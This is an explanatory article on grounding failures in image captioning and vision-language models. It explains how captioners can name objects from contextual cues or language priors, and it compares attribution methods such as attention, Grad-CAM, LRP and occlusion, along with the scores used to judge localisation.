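# Grounding failures in image captioning: when a model names an object from its surroundings

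## What is a grounding failure in a caption?

An image captioning model takes in a photograph and produces a sentence describing it, such as "a dog asleep on a sofa". A grounding failure happens when the model names an object without relying on the part of the image that shows it.

For example, a bathroom photograph shows a white sink under a mirror, with a toothbrush beside the sink. A captioning model correctly describes it as "a bathroom sink with a toothbrush next to it", but we can't tell from the caption what led the model to use the word "toothbrush". The model may have relied on the handle and bristles, or on the sink, since toothbrushes appear near sinks in many photographs and a model can learn that pairing from its training images.

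*Grounding* is the dependence of a generated word on the part of the image that shows what the word names. If a model generates "toothbrush" because the image shows a sink, the sink is a *contextual cue*, something in the image other than the named object that makes the object likely. The words already in the caption can have a similar effect. After "a bathroom sink with a", the word "toothbrush" is fairly likely even without the image. The likelihood of a word given only the preceding words is the *language prior*. Grounding differs from *localisation*, which means finding where in the image an object is. A system might draw a correct box round the toothbrush even if it generated the word because of the sink.

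Much of the research on the question uses COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) described in *Microsoft COCO*. Each photograph has five human-written captions, and the 2014 release includes masks (outlines of individual objects) for 80 categories. To get cluttered scenes, they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs of categories, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with scenes. The average photograph contains 3.5 of the categories, and only one in ten contains just one, so models trained on COCO get few examples of an object on its own.

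### How a captioner arrives at a word

A captioner builds its sentence one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. It then adds a word, in the simplest case the most probable one, and repeats the process.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) brought soft attention from machine translation to captioning. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each a list of numbers describing one part of the picture. Before each word, the model computes a positive weight for every location, with the weights summing to one. It then uses the weighted average of the vectors to help predict the next word. The weights depend on the words so far, so the same photograph can get different weights after "a bathroom" than after "a bathroom sink with a".

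*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with *region proposals*, boxes that an object detector suggests. In the bathroom, the sink, the mirror and the toothbrush might each get a box. The detector also predicts a label for each box, but the captioner, called Up-Down, receives only a vector of 2,048 numbers for each box, not its label. These vectors are written $v_1, \dots, v_k$. Two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which carry a running state from one step to the next) then produce the caption.

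At step $t$ an "attention LSTM" takes in the word just written, the previous output of the other LSTM, and the plain average $\bar{v}$ of all the region vectors. From its output $h_t^1$ the model computes a weight $\alpha_{i,t}$ for each region, and with these weights it forms

$$\hat{v}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_{i,t}\, v_i .$$

A "language LSTM" takes in $\hat{v}_t$ together with $h_t^1$, and its output gives the probabilities over the vocabulary.

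The sink can influence the word "toothbrush" in several ways here. Its box may get some of the weight in $\hat{v}_t$. It also contributes to $\bar{v}$ at every step, whatever the weights are, and once the caption contains the word "sink", that word can influence every later one. Even if the model put all its weight on the toothbrush box, information about the sink would still reach the language LSTM through $h_t^1$. The attention weights alone therefore do not show what a word depended on. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) similarly point out in *Taking a HINT* that a model can attend to the right region and still disregard its content in favour of a language prior.

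Standard training does little to stop a model from using these routes. It raises the probability of each word of a human caption, given the image and the preceding words, but the loss has no term for where in the image the evidence lies. The model has to learn grounding from *co-occurrence*, meaning what appears together in the training images and captions. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that correlations between words are easier to learn than correlations between words and images, because a word has the same form each time it occurs, while the thing it names looks different in every photograph.

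Some words should come from the text. The captioner in *Knowing When to Look* (2016) has a learned gate that sets how much each word draws on the image. After training, the gate gave the image less influence on words such as "of" and "a". It is a problem when a *visual word*, one that names something with a location in the image, comes from the text in the same way, like the sofa that a model in *Watch What You Just Said* (2016) inferred from "a man sitting".

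Vision-language models (VLMs) have since replaced these captioners. A VLM is a language model that takes image features as input alongside text. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. In LLaVA, an early and simple example from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single trained matrix that converts the encoder's features into vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. Its successor LLaVA 1.5 divides the image into 576 patches and turns each into one "visual token". The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of an instruction such as "Describe the image" and continues the sequence. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent family of models with the same three parts, but in these a small network merges each two-by-two block of visual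 features into a single token.

If $V$ stands for the visual tokens and $T$ for the instruction, the probability of a caption $Y$ of $L$ tokens is

$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) .$$

Each token still depends on both the image and the earlier text, but neither the formula nor the usual training fixes how much each contributes. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss that covers only the text tokens, so training also scores the words and not whether the image supports them.

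A visual token corresponds to a location in the picture, but *ConvCue* (2026) notes that it may also carry context acquired inside the vision encoder. The token at the toothbrush's position, for example, may carry information about the sink. An experiment by Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, gives some idea of how far information spreads. They replaced the visual tokens at one object's position, about 13 of the 576, with an average token and asked LLaVA 1.5 to describe the images. A third of the previously correct mentions of the object disappeared. When they replaced the adjacent tokens as well, about 33 in all, 72% disappeared. The comparison does not show whether the encoder had spread information about the object into neighbouring tokens or the model also relied on the object's immediate surroundings.

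### Three cases behind one word

Suppose a model writes "toothbrush" in a caption. The word is grounded if it is correct and the model wrote it because of the toothbrush in the photograph. In that case, if someone paints the toothbrush out, the model no longer writes the word.

A model may also correctly write "toothbrush" because of the sink in the picture, or because of the preceding words "a bathroom sink with a", rather than because of the toothbrush itself. In that case, it still writes "toothbrush" after the toothbrush is removed from the picture.

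The word can also be wrong because the photograph contains no toothbrush, an error called *object hallucination*. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a caption that describes a woman with a phone sitting on a bench, though there is no bench in the image. Such an error can come from a contextual cue, the language prior, or a visual mistake, such as taking a comb for a toothbrush.

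A word can depend on the object it names to different degrees. Suppose a model gives "toothbrush" a probability of 0.60 for the original photograph. If the probability falls to 0.05 when the toothbrush is painted out, the word depends almost entirely on the object. If it falls only to 0.58, the word depends almost entirely on everything else. If it falls to 0.30, both contribute, and whether the word counts as grounded depends on the threshold one chooses.

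A reader cannot tell a grounded "toothbrush" from a correct but ungrounded one from the caption alone, because the two captions can be identical. Any score that uses only text has the same limitation. The most relevant is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) defined as the similarity between a generated caption and several human captions of the same image. It compares runs of one to four words and gives less weight to runs that are common across the dataset. The evaluation server described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) reports it alongside other text-based scores. CIDEr does not use the image, so "toothbrush" gets the same score whether or not it was grounded. It also does not reliably penalise hallucination. The caption with the non-existent bench scored 0.87, while another model's caption for the same photograph, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54.

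Separating the cases requires changing the image or examining the model's computation. Attribution methods do the latter by scoring parts of the image by how much they contribute to a word. Models sometimes name an object from context even after it has been removed, so when Neo and colleagues chose images for their experiment, they covered each target object with noise and kept only the images on which the model named the object before but not afterwards. That left 4,318 images. Their 72% therefore describes images on which the model had already been found to need the object, not captions in general.

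The same ambiguity affects visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image in natural language. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) published a dataset of about 760,000 such questions. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example "What color are the bananas?" A model can answer "yellow" from the question alone and will be right for most photographs.

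### Why a correct but ungrounded word matters

A grounding failure matters even when the caption is true, because the learned association that produced the correct word can also produce a hallucinated one. If a model writes "toothbrush" because the photograph shows a sink, it will also write "toothbrush" for a sink with no toothbrush, and that caption will be false.

The association can also make a model miss or misname an object that is present. A model that relies on a sink to recognize a toothbrush may leave out a toothbrush on an office desk or call it a pen. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) point out in *Putting visual object recognition in context* that recognition networks mislabel or miss objects in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a cow in the ocean. Context can even override a clearly visible object. In *Aligning where to see and what to tell* (2015), a model described a baby's toothbrush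 as a slice of pizza when its scene input was changed to one about food, although the photograph stayed the same.

Ordinary test sets hide much of this because their bathrooms resemble those in the training set. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested captioners on a *robust split* of COCO, in which the object pairs in the test captions do not occur in the training captions. For a version of Up-Down that works on a grid of features, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% on the usual split to 11.3% on the robust one. We would expect such a rise from a model that relies on familiar pairings, but some of it may have other causes, since the two splits also differ in their training and test images. These errors matter most for readers who cannot check the caption against the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research on visually impaired people, many of whom prefer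 a correct caption to a more complete one.

### When context is good evidence

People also rely on context, and they are often right to. Lin and colleagues built COCO partly because many objects in everyday photographs are so small or ambiguous in appearance that people can identify them only from their surroundings. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer, Schmidt and Võ, 2021), people named objects more accurately when the objects fitted the scene (a perfume bottle in a bathroom) than when they did not (a pinecone in the same room).

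Zhang and colleagues measured how the benefit varies with object size. They marked an object's position with a box, showed a COCO photograph for a fifth of a second, and asked people to name the object by typing one word. When people saw only the contents of the box, they were right 14% of the time for the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and 67% of the time for the largest. Showing the full photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to about two thirds, but by only 1.1 for the largest. Blur and other damage have much the same effect as small size. In *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, Wischnewski and Peelen (2021) found that people recognised degraded objects in a scene about as well as intact objects on their own (76.7% against 75.8%) in a task with eight categories. In earlier work they cite, people recognised degraded objects more than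 70% of the time in a scene and 37% of the time without one.

Context can mislead people too. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) placed objects in scenes that break the usual rules, for instance by making them float or giving them the wrong neighbours, and in some of these conditions people did worse than with no context at all. So making some errors in odd scenes does not by itself show that a captioner is worse than a person.

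Using context is reasonable in these experiments because there is an object to interpret. If a pale streak of twenty pixels lies beside a sink, the sink is a good reason to read the streak as a toothbrush rather than a pen, and a good captioner should use it. The captioner should need little help from the sink to recognize a large, sharp image of a toothbrush. If there is no streak, the sink supports only a guess. Wischnewski and Peelen did include a task in which they cut the object out of the scene and asked people what it had been. Those people knew they were guessing, but someone who reads "a bathroom sink with a toothbrush next to it" can't tell that the toothbrush is a guess.

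## How can one find out which part of an image produced a word?

An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores each part of the input by its contribution to one output word. For the caption "a bathroom sink with a toothbrush next to it", one can compute a map for "toothbrush" and check whether it is brightest on the toothbrush or on the sink. There are several ways to compute such a map, which define "contribution" differently and can give different results for the same word.

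A map can be judged by its *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the model's output depends on, or by its *plausibility*, which is how well it matches what people consider the right evidence. Suppose a model wrote "toothbrush" because of the sink. A map that is bright on the toothbrush would look right to most people but would be unfaithful. A faithful map would be bright on the sink and reveal the grounding failure, even though it would look like a mistake.

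Some evaluations of attribution methods measure only plausibility. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2017), took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for each kind, and asked 43 crowd workers which kind a map showed. The workers were right 61% of the time with the paper's best method and 44% with an older one. People could read the new maps more easily, but the test didn't measure whether the network had used the highlighted pixels.

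### Attention weights

Up-Down computes a weight for every region before it writes "toothbrush", so one can make a map without extra computation by shading each box according to its weight. If the toothbrush box has a weight of 0.5, the sink 0.3 and the mirror 0.2, then half of the mixture that the model uses at that step comes from the toothbrush's vector.

This map leaves out any influence on the word that doesn't pass through the mixture. A region with a small weight can also have a large effect on the word if the later layers respond strongly to its vector. And since the weights are never negative, they can't show that something in the image made "toothbrush" less likely.

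Newer models have no single set of attention weights to draw. *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* contrasts early captioners, whose one attention layer was easy to visualise, with transformers, which have several attention layers and several "heads" (parallel attention computations) in each. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads would give 1,024 maps for the word "toothbrush". Averaging them would treat every head as equally influential. From the second layer on, the weights also apply to vectors that already mix information from several positions, so a high weight on the toothbrush's position does not necessarily mean that the information came from there.

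VLMs also put high attention on a few image tokens, called *attention sinks*, that have little to do with the word. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced these tokens to extremely large values in certain dimensions of their vectors, and found that removing the tokens did not hurt the models' performance. The brightest spot in an attention map for "toothbrush" could therefore be a patch of blank wall that the model does not need.

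### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses gradients, which here are the rates at which a word's score changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. It computes them at the last convolutional layer of the image network, which outputs a stack of grids called feature maps. In VGG-16, the image network of many early captioners, this layer outputs 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells each. One map might have high values wherever the image shows bristles, and another wherever it shows white porcelain.

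Let $y$ be the score for "toothbrush" (for captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability) and $A^k_{ij}$ the value of grid $k$ in cell $(i,j)$. The first step averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells of a grid, which gives the grid one weight:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

The second step adds up the grids with these weights and sets any negative result to zero:

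$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Suppose the bristle grid has a weight of 0.8, the porcelain grid 0.3, and a third grid, which responds to towels, −0.5. If each cell is nonzero in only one grid, a toothbrush cell with a bristle value of 2 scores 1.6, and a sink cell with a porcelain value of 3 scores 0.9. A towel cell scores below zero, so the map shows zero there. The map would be brightest on the toothbrush and still clearly visible on the sink, as we would want if the model had used both.

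Grad-CAM removes negative cells because they probably belong to other objects, and its maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, it shows no evidence against a word, and neither does attention.

Grad-CAM needs only gradients, so it also works on captioners without attention. The *Grad-CAM* paper shows this with a caption that mentions a pizza and a man. The map covered both and left out a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention. But the map is coarse. On a 14-by-14 grid, a toothbrush may fill only one or two cells, and one of those may also include the rim of the sink. For finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the result of *guided backpropagation*, which follows the gradient down to the pixels and discards negative values along the way.

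Up-Down receives region vectors instead of a grid, so in *Taking a HINT* Selvaraju and colleagues adapted the method. If $P^r_i$ is the $i$-th of the numbers that describe region $r$, and $o$ is the word's score, the importance of the region is

$$\alpha^r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i} .$$

This is simpler than the original formula because it doesn't multiply the gradients by the feature values. It measures how the score would change if every number in the region's vector rose by the same small amount. The result can be positive or negative, and the paper uses it only to rank the regions. The paper also computes it for the correct word instead of the word the model chose, so one can see which regions favour "toothbrush" even when the model wrote "comb".

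Unlike attention weights, these gradients depend on every layer between the region and the word, including those after the attention step. However, they measure only the effect of small changes. If a model assigns "toothbrush" such a high probability that slightly fainter bristles would not affect it, the gradient at the bristles is close to zero, even though removing them might change the word. *Integrated Gradients* reduces this problem by adding up the gradients at small steps from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real image.

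### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the word's score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) adapts this method to captioning models with attention.

Consider one unit $j$ in the network. It receives inputs $y_i$, multiplies them by weights $w_{ij}$ and adds them up with a constant $b_j$, so that $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij} y_i + b_j$. If the unit has relevance $R_j$, the epsilon rule gives input $i$ the share

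$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{y_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} .$$

An input that feeds several units receives a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares. The small constant $\epsilon$, 0.01 in these experiments, keeps the divisor away from zero, so the shares don't become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel.

Suppose the output unit for "toothbrush" has a score of 4: 3 from a feature for bristles, 2 from a feature for porcelain and −1 from a feature for towels. The rule gives the three features almost exactly 3, 2 and −1. It then divides each feature's amount among that feature's own inputs in the same way. Sun and colleagues used this rule for the LSTM and fully connected layers, and a related rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, for the convolutional layers.

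Attention complicates LRP because the model computes the attention weights from the image and the preceding words, and following relevance back through that calculation is complicated. Sun and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as fixed numbers. The attended vector is then a weighted sum, and the epsilon rule can divide its relevance among the regions. The resulting scores measure what the attended regions contributed, but not what led the model to attend to them. If a sink led the model to attend to the counter beside it, where the toothbrush lies, the sink receives no relevance for that influence.

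LRP also passes relevance back through the earlier steps of the caption, and at each step some of it reaches the model's input word. For "toothbrush", this produces a heatmap over the pixels and a separate score for each of the preceding words "a", "bathroom", "sink", "with" and "a". Both kinds of score can be negative. Attention weights over regions don't score the words, so the main advantage of LRP for our question is that it can separate reliance on the image from reliance on the preceding text.

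This doesn't completely separate the influence of the image from that of earlier words, though. If "sink" gets most of the relevance for "toothbrush", the model relied on its own earlier word, but it may have based that word on the sink in the photograph. The pixel heatmap for "toothbrush" leaves out this indirect influence because the backward pass stops at "sink". Tracing it back to the photograph would require a second heatmap, for "sink".

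Sun and colleagues also looked at words the models had hallucinated. In five of their six examples, one of which describes a bedroom with a television, the heatmap had mostly negative scores, which suggests that the word came from the preceding text. In the sixth, "a man holding a banana", the heatmap had positive scores on a yellow frisbee, so the model had apparently mistaken the frisbee for a banana.

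If this pattern were reliable, LRP scores could be used to flag hallucinated words. Sun and colleagues tested this on 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated words from Flickr30K, another captioning dataset. Their measure can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best statistic from the LRP heatmaps reached 0.602. The same statistic from Grad-CAM reached 0.594, and the model's own gate between image and text, which requires no extra computation, reached 0.601. So LRP can suggest a cause for a particular error, but its heatmaps were only slightly better than guessing at separating correct words from hallucinated ones, and hardly better than the gate.

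### Occlusion

Occlusion is the most direct method. It hides part of the image, runs the model again and measures how much the word's score falls.

To test the word "toothbrush", one gives the model the original photograph and the words "a bathroom sink with a", and records the probability that the next word is "toothbrush", say 0.60. One then covers the toothbrush and records the probability again with the same words, say 0.25. Covering only the sink gives, say, 0.40. Covering the toothbrush lowered the probability by 0.35 and covering the sink lowered it by 0.20, so the word depended on both, and more on the toothbrush. Repeating this for every region produces a map of how much the word depended on each one.

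The effect of covering part of an image depends on whether the preceding words stay the same. If the model writes a new caption each time, "toothbrush" may disappear only because the earlier words changed. If the words stay fixed, the model still receives the word "sink" after someone has covered the sink. The drop of 0.20 would then measure only what the visible sink adds beyond the word "sink", and the sink's total influence could be larger.

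Hiding one thing at a time can also miss evidence that something else in the image can replace. For example, a model might need only the toothbrush or the sink to produce a word. Covering either one alone might lower the word's probability from 0.60 to 0.55, while covering both lowers it to 0.05. The two single tests would suggest that neither object mattered. Region proposals cause a similar problem because their boxes overlap. If one removes the vector for the toothbrush's own box, the box for the whole counter may still contain the toothbrush.

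To test whether a VLM's word depends on an object, one can cover the object in the photograph or replace the visual tokens at its position, as Neo and colleagues did with LLaVA 1.5. Covering the pixels removes the object before the vision encoder processes the image. Replacing the tokens doesn't remove information the encoder has already passed to other tokens, so if the model still produces the word, it could still depend on the object.

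Occlusion is slow because it runs the model once for each region, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. This is largely why researchers use the other methods and have kept occlusion as a standard for checking them.

### How closely do the other maps match occlusion?

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju and colleagues ran this check on the visual question answering (VQA) version of Up-Down. For each image, they masked the vector of one region at a time and recorded how much the score of the predicted answer changed. They then ranked the regions by this change and compared the ranking with those given by attention and by gradient importance. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.10 for attention and 0.48 for gradient importance.

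The low figure for attention is surprising because in this model, unlike the captioning version, the image affects the answer only through the attention-weighted mixture. The weights were still a very poor guide to which regions mattered. The remaining explanation is that the later layers use some vectors much more than others, whatever their weights.

The 0.48 agreement between gradient importance and occlusion needs more caution. Both methods measure the effect of changing a region's vector, either slightly (gradient importance) or by removing it (occlusion), so some agreement is expected. The value is also far from 1, so on many images the region ranked first by gradient will not be the one whose removal has the largest effect.

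The earlier *Grad-CAM* paper reports similar comparisons for an image classifier and for a VQA model without attention.

| Model | Method | Rank correlation with occlusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Grad-CAM | 0.25 | *Grad-CAM* |
| Image classifier | Guided backpropagation | 0.17 | *Grad-CAM* |
| VQA model without attention | Grad-CAM | 0.60 | *Grad-CAM* |
| VQA model without attention | Guided backpropagation | 0.42 | *Grad-CAM* |
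| Up-Down for VQA | Gradient importance | 0.48 | *Taking a HINT* |
| Up-Down for VQA | Attention weights | 0.10 | *Taking a HINT* |

Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion ranges from 0.25 to 0.60 depending on the model and the task, so a good result on one model may not hold for another. None of these figures comes from a captioning model.

The VQA model without attention also shows how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Its Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of only 0.136 with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions, against 0.60 with occlusion maps. The Grad-CAM maps matched what the model depended on fairly well, but the model mostly depended on different things than people did. Someone who judged the maps by their resemblance to human attention would have called them poor.

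### Removing the evidence from captioners

For captioners, the closest equivalent is a pair of ablation experiments by Sun and colleagues, who removed whatever each method had marked as most relevant to see what changed. If a method finds what the model uses to produce a word, removing that input should lower the model's confidence in the word or stop the model from writing it.

The image experiment used 9,645 object words that a captioner had written for COCO images. Each image was divided into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the relevance in each patch was added up, and the 20 highest-scoring patches were replaced with the average colour of the training images. The model then captioned the altered image. The word disappeared from the caption more often when the patches were chosen with LRP, Guided Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation than with attention or plain Grad-CAM.

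VGG-16 produces its 14-by-14 grid from an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 784 patches of the size used in the experiment. Hiding 20 of them therefore covered about 2.6% of the image. This may favour the three methods that did best, all of which score individual pixels. Their 20 patches can be scattered over the most informative edges and textures, while those chosen from a 14-by-14 map come in blocks of about four. The result is good evidence that the pixel-level methods find details the model needs, but weaker evidence that they are better at telling whether the model used the toothbrush or the sink, since a coarse map might do that just as well.

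The other experiment changed the text instead of the image. For each word after the sixth position, the researchers removed the three preceding words with the highest relevance and measured the change in the word's probability. For example, to test "field" in "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", they removed "sitting", "in" and "a", so that the model had to continue from "a red fire hydrant in the grass". They excluded earlier words, such as "toothbrush" in our caption, because too little text precedes them.

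The test covered two captioners, with more than 11,000 object words for each, and several thousand words such as "a" and "the". Removing three words picked using LRP or the gradient methods lowered the probability more often, and by more, than removing three words at random. LRP produced the most frequent and largest drops. Attention could not be tested this way because it has no scores for the preceding words.

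The word scores from LRP therefore carry information about what the captioner depends on. The experiment also confirms that object words in these captioners depend on the preceding text, since removing a few well-chosen words made them less likely even though the image was unchanged. But some of the drop may come from the damage to the sentence, because a model trained only on complete captions will predict any next word less confidently when earlier words are missing. Removing random words also damages the sentence, so comparing the two drops is more informative than the size of the first drop alone.

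### Objections to the maps and the tests

Masked images, like broken sentences, are unlike anything in the training set. If a grey rectangle covers the toothbrush beside a sink, the model's confidence in "toothbrush" may fall because the image is strange rather than because the toothbrush is hidden. The mask's shape can also reveal the object, as a long thin one might here. Painting in a realistic counter avoids the grey rectangle, but the new pixels also provide context. A useful control is to hide an equally large area elsewhere in the image and compare the two drops in confidence. The rank correlations above have the same problem because they take occlusion as the standard, so a low correlation might in principle be due to a fault in the occlusion.

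Another objection is that some maps depend very little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers and computed the maps again. A network with random parameters cannot recognize a toothbrush, so a faithful map should change completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

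This seems to conflict with the image experiment of Sun and colleagues, in which these same two methods were among the best. The strong edges of objects could explain both results. If a method marks the strongest edges in a photograph, hiding them will often obscure the object, even if the method has picked up little about the model. The *Grad-CAM* paper also reports that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". If a method gives the same map for "toothbrush" and "sink", we cannot use it to find out which of the two objects produced the word.

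Sun and colleagues acknowledge that LRP, too, has failed certain sanity checks. They reply that LRP and guided backpropagation gave more coherent maps than other gradient methods in a study of brain scans, and that one should judge a method by several criteria. Using several criteria is sensible, but coherence is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The word experiment is a better defence of LRP, because there the scores predicted what the model would do.

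The choice of attribution method can change which model appears to be better grounded. *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* scores three transformer captioners on whether the region with the highest attribution matches the noun in meaning. With plain gradients, a standard transformer scored 75.2 on COCO and a more elaborate one scored 80.7. With Integrated Gradients, the order was reversed, with 79.3 for the standard model and 75.2 for the elaborate one. The captioners were the same both times, so at least one of the two rankings is wrong about how well grounded they are.

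The same study replaced the detector's regions with features from a vision transformer, the type of image encoder that most VLMs use. The captions were about as good or slightly better, but the standard model's score with Integrated Gradients fell from 79.3 to 69.0. The study interprets this as a loss of grounding. The model may indeed rely less on the right objects, but the map may also just have become noisier. With a detector, the method scores a limited number of boxes that already fit the objects, whereas with a vision transformer it has to follow the gradients through the whole encoder to the pixels and then add them up over the boxes.

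## How is localisation scored?

Researchers often judge a captioner by whether its attribution maps highlight the objects it names. Several scores measure this, and the same map can do well on one and poorly on another. Most are based on the assumption that the object's location is the right evidence, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

For example, a bathroom photograph might be divided into 100 cells, with the toothbrush filling 4 and the box round the sink filling 20. One cell, containing the end of the toothbrush, is in both groups. The map for "toothbrush" puts 10% of its total on the toothbrush's cells, 60% on the other 19 sink cells and 30% on the remaining 77. If each share is spread evenly, a toothbrush cell has 2.5% of the total, a sink cell about 3.2% and any other cell about 0.4%.

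### Scores for a single map

The *pointing game* uses only the highest point of the map. The map scores a hit if that point lies on the object, and a dataset's score is the share of maps that hit. The game needs the object's box or mask but no threshold. In the example, the highest values are on the sink, so the map misses. A second map might put 5% of its total on one bristle cell and spread the rest evenly over the other 99 cells. It would score a hit, although only about 8% of its total is on the toothbrush, which is less than in the first map.

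*Correctness* is the share of the map that lies on the object. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, defined it for attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight at location $i$ and $R$ is the region that the word describes, then

$$\text{correctness} = \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i .$$

A phrase such as "a group of people" gets the highest score among its words, so a vague map for "of" doesn't lower the model's score.

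Gradient methods and LRP also give negative scores. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention*, an earlier version of *Explain and Improve*, therefore set the negative scores to zero and divide by the total that is left. With $E_{ij}$ for the score of pixel $(i,j)$,

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} \max(E_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i,j} \max(E_{ij}, 0)} .$$

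The toothbrush map has a correctness of 0.10. The toothbrush fills 4% of the image, so a map spread evenly over the image would get 0.04. The toothbrush map therefore gets 2.5 times the chance score, even though most of it is on the sink.

Correctness is a share of the image's contribution to the word, so it doesn't depend on how large that contribution was. Suppose "toothbrush" came almost entirely from the preceding words, and the photograph's small contribution came from the bristles. Correctness would be 1, even though the model relied on the language prior. The other map scores wouldn't detect this reliance either.

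*Intersection over union* (IoU) compares two regions by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. For a predicted region $P$ and an object region $O$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap O|}{|P \cup O|} .$$

A heatmap has no outline, so we must first choose a threshold. If we keep only cells with at least 80% of the map's highest value, the 19 sink cells remain, and the smallest box round them is the sink box. It shares one cell with the toothbrush, and together they cover 4 + 20 − 1 = 23 cells, so the IoU is 1/23, or about 0.04. At a threshold of 50%, the toothbrush's four cells also remain, which makes 23 cells in total, and the IoU rises to 4/23, or about 0.17. Both values are far below 0.5, a common requirement for a correct localisation, but although they come from the same map, the second is four times the first.

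*Spearman rank correlation* suits captioners such as Up-Down, which work with regions. One ranks the regions by their importance for the word, and then again by how much of each region the object's mask fills. If $d_r$ is the difference between the two ranks of region $r$, and none of the $n$ regions tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_r d_r^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

Selvaraju and colleagues compare importance with object masks in this way in *Taking a HINT*.

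Suppose the photograph has four regions: the toothbrush, the counter under it, the sink and the mirror. The toothbrush's mask fills all of its own region, 4 of the counter's 30 cells, one of the sink's 20 and none of the mirror's, so the order by mask coverage is toothbrush, counter, sink, mirror. The order by average map value per cell is sink, toothbrush, counter, mirror. The toothbrush and the counter are each one place off, the sink is two places off, and the mirror is in the same place. The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

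That is a fairly good correlation for a map that ranks the wrong object first. Ties also limit the correlation when there are dozens of regions. Most regions don't overlap the toothbrush, so they share last place in the mask ranking, but their importance scores all differ. As a result, even a map that ranks the toothbrush first can't reach a correlation of 1.

### Scores for whole captions

Zhou and colleagues introduced two scores in 2019 with their captioning model Grounded Video Description (GVD), which count how many of a captioner's object words are both correct and correctly localised. Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision*, set out the formulas. A word counts as localised if the region the model attends to has an IoU above 0.5 with the object's true box. Let $A$ be the number of object words in the generated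 captions and $B$ the number in the human ones. $C$ is the number of generated object words that are correct, $D$ is the corresponding number in the human captions, and $E$ is the number that are both correct and localised. Then

$$P_{\text{all}} = \frac{E}{A}, \quad R_{\text{all}} = \frac{E}{B}, \quad P_{\text{loc}} = \frac{E}{C}, \quad R_{\text{loc}} = \frac{E}{D}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

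F1-all therefore counts every object word, while F1-loc counts only the correctly generated ones. Suppose a captioner names a sink, a toothbrush and a towel, and the human captions name a sink, a toothbrush, a mirror and a cup. "Sink" and "toothbrush" are correct, but the model attended to the sink when generating both, so only "sink" is localised. F1-all is 0.29, from a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/4. F1-loc is 0.5, because one of the two correct words is localised.

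The original scores are lower than this example suggests because they are computed for each object class and then averaged. If a captioner never writes "toothbrush", that class counts as zero. Ma and colleagues found that their captioners wrote only about 45% of the annotated object words in the validation set of Flickr30k Entities, a dataset that links phrases in captions to boxes. They therefore added versions that compute the scores for each caption instead.

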